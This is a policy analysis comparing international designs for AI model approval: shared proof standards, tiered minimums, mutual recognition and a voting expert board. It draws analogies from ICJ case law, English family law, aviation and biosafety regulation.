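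In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ruled on whether Serbia was responsible for genocide. Citing a 1949 case, it said that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive". For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty suited to the seriousness of the allegation. The court decided that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it. The two charges depended on different facts, so the difference in standard does not by itself explain the result.

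The International Court of Justice has never published a full scale of standards of proof, and some of its judges have criticized this. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the United States claimed that Iran was behind attacks on shipping in the Gulf, and the court found the evidence insufficient. Judge Buergenthal objected that the court had not explained what standard the evidence had failed to meet. Judge Higgins wrote that states had little to guide them in preparing a case beyond a general agreement that more serious charges require more confidence in the evidence. In a 2010 dispute over pollution from a pulp mill, Judge Greenwood argued that the balance of probabilities should be enough, since a higher standard would make environmental harm almost impossible to prove.

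States accept a graded standard without numbers and have kept bringing cases to a court that uses one. The vagueness probably helps, because the judges come from legal systems that treat proof differently, and a precise scale might have divided them. But a state that loses can say the court raised the standard to suit the result. Under a similar rule, AI developers would not know what evidence to bring, and their governments would suspect that each refusal was political. The American gain-of-function policy, which leaves "substantial risk" undefined, has already caused such complaints within one country.

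The court's rule also fits AI awkwardly, because it requires more proof against the accused state when the charge is graver. Copied directly, it would require more proof from a regulator before it could stop a more dangerous model. The underlying principle, that proof should be strongest where a mistake would do the most damage, still carries over. For the court, that mistake is wrongly finding a state responsible for genocide, whereas for an AI authority it is approving a model that causes a catastrophe. The stronger proof must therefore come from the developer.

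In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords, then the highest English court, rejected a sliding scale for civil cases and kept the balance of probabilities. The trial judge could not decide whether a girl's allegation of abuse by her stepfather was true, and the Lords held that an unproved allegation could not support a prediction that other children in the family were at risk. Lord Hoffmann compared the law to a binary system, in which a court treats a fact as either having happened or not.

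The Lords' approach is much clearer than the international court's, and it would give states one number to negotiate instead of one for each tier. But it would work badly for deciding whether a model has a dangerous ability. An unsure regulator would have to treat the ability as absent, while AI companies' rule-out tests treat it as present. The Lords could also impose their answer on every family court in England, but no institution can impose a standard of proof on the United States and China.

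States would probably find it fairly easy to negotiate one fixed treaty standard for past facts, such as how much compute a training run used. They would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate about what a model will do.

### One scale and one gradient

In theory, the simplest arrangement is for every state to use the same tiers and require the same confidence in each. Aviation is the best precedent, since American and European regulators both set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

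The aviation precedent is limited, because even those two regulators took more than twenty years to align their written rules. Manufacturers on both sides also needed to sell aircraft in each other's markets, whereas leading American AI companies do not offer their models in China.

National pathogen lists are evidence against a single scale. Countries with the same facts put rabies and dengue in different groups, sometimes for good local reasons, such as whether mosquitoes that can carry dengue live there. Local conditions are a weaker reason for separate scales for AI, since a stolen model works equally well everywhere. Countries do differ in how exposed their power grids or hospitals are to a cyberattack, but even a strict state would have trouble keeping the model out.

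The Trump administration would object first. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate as well as his support. The new Democratic majority there is 56 seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). China calls for the United Nations to take a central role in governing AI and would resist a scale that Washington and its allies wrote. Countries with no AI industry might object to the numbers if the United States and China agreed on something close to 10%.

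### Common tiers with a shared minimum

States could instead agree on where the tiers begin and the minimum proof each requires, and let any country ask for more. The FRONTIER Act offers a parallel within the United States. The bill originally would have barred US states from adding new duties in several areas, but in November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of changes that would let more protective state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

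Biosafety supports the idea that states could agree on tiers. It has four common risk groups, national lists of pathogens and core requirements for every laboratory. Countries accepted these arrangements partly because the WHO's guidance left decisions to each of them.

States could agree on common tiers and still demand very different levels of proof. Metal-on-metal hip implants spent decades in the highest-risk class of medical devices in the United States without having to meet that class's standard of proof. Under a treaty, two countries might both report that a model had passed the top tier when one had required a safety case and the other a short summary of test results.

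The minimum standard also matters more for AI than for hip implants, because the harm can cross borders. Suppose strict countries approve five models, each at their limit of a 1% chance of disaster, and a lenient country approves one at its limit of 10%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 14%, compared with about 6% if all six models had a 1% chance. The lenient country accounts for most of the risk, and stricter rules elsewhere do little to offset it.

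Companies would dislike the extra layer of national rules. In the United States, the technology trade group CCIA has campaigned for a single national standard and warned about fragmented regulation. Strict countries would worry that developers would move to countries that required only the minimum. Still, this design has the best chance of winning early signatures, because a government that accepts it gives up only the freedom to require less than the minimum. Governments would bargain hardest over how high to set that minimum in the top tier.

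### Accepting each other's approvals

Mutual recognition would let a model approved in one state go on sale in the others without a second full review. Aviation regulators similarly do not usually repeat the whole assessment of a foreign aircraft. Avoiding duplicate reviews is valuable when few people in the world are qualified to review a frontier safety case.

The main warning is the 737 MAX, where countries that relied on the FAA had in effect relied on Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would react, which the FAA had not examined closely enough. The European medical device system adds another problem, because a manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that reviews its product. If a developer could apply to any of five approvers, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, it would have about a 23% chance of getting the model through by applying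 to each until one passed it.

To recognize each other's approvals, states also need to see what the other checked. Foreign governments cannot rely on an American approval while the testing framework is secret, and the export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that the United States would not readily share the models either.

Mutual recognition of approvals would probably begin among allies, because the United States and China would be the first to object to recognising each other's. Two groups are already forming. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, reports that the American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories and that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, has 37 members. Neither group has a common safety standard. If each recognised only its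 own approvals, companies in countries that belong to both, such as Kazakhstan, could use models that had passed either test, so the weaker test would set the safety standard there.

A narrower agreement seems more achievable, in which states accept each other's test results but still make their own decisions. A laboratory in Singapore might confirm that a model had failed a biological test, and officials in Washington and Beijing would then apply their own limits of 10% or 1% to that finding. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing practices could lead to such an agreement, because the states would only have to agree about past facts.

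### A board that votes

The last design has an international board decide on the most capable models. In the proposal described earlier, a training run above the upper compute threshold would need approval from a supermajority of experts and every participating country. States would not need to agree on a numerical standard of proof, because the voting rule would determine how cautious the board was.

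International experts have examined a sensitive national decision before. A panel that included aviation officials from the United States, China and Europe reviewed the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX and openly criticised the agency. But the panel was advisory, and it met after two crashes. A board that could stop a training run would need much more authority, and would need it before anything had gone wrong.

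Under American biosafety policy, borderline experiments must wait for permission from a new independent reviewer, which the government did not appear to have set up by early December. A deadlocked AI board would likewise delay safe models and the evidence that developers could gather by studying them.

Deadlock is likely if the experts vote with their governments. Suppose the board has nine members and needs six votes to approve a run, and the American and Chinese groups each choose four members. Neither group could approve its own models even with the ninth member's support, and either could block the other's. Models would then pass only when the two sides traded approvals, and a traded approval would not be evidence that a model was safe. The International Court of Justice gives some reason to expect experts to vote this way. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de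 Figueiredo, 2005) found strong evidence that its judges favour the states that appoint them.

Both leading powers would object to letting foreigners stop their most important projects, and companies would object to showing trade secrets to a board that included their competitors' governments. Smaller countries would probably be the design's strongest supporters, since they bear most of the risk in the earlier example and currently have no vote on it. But they would object to giving every country a veto if that let one powerful state block a model they wanted.
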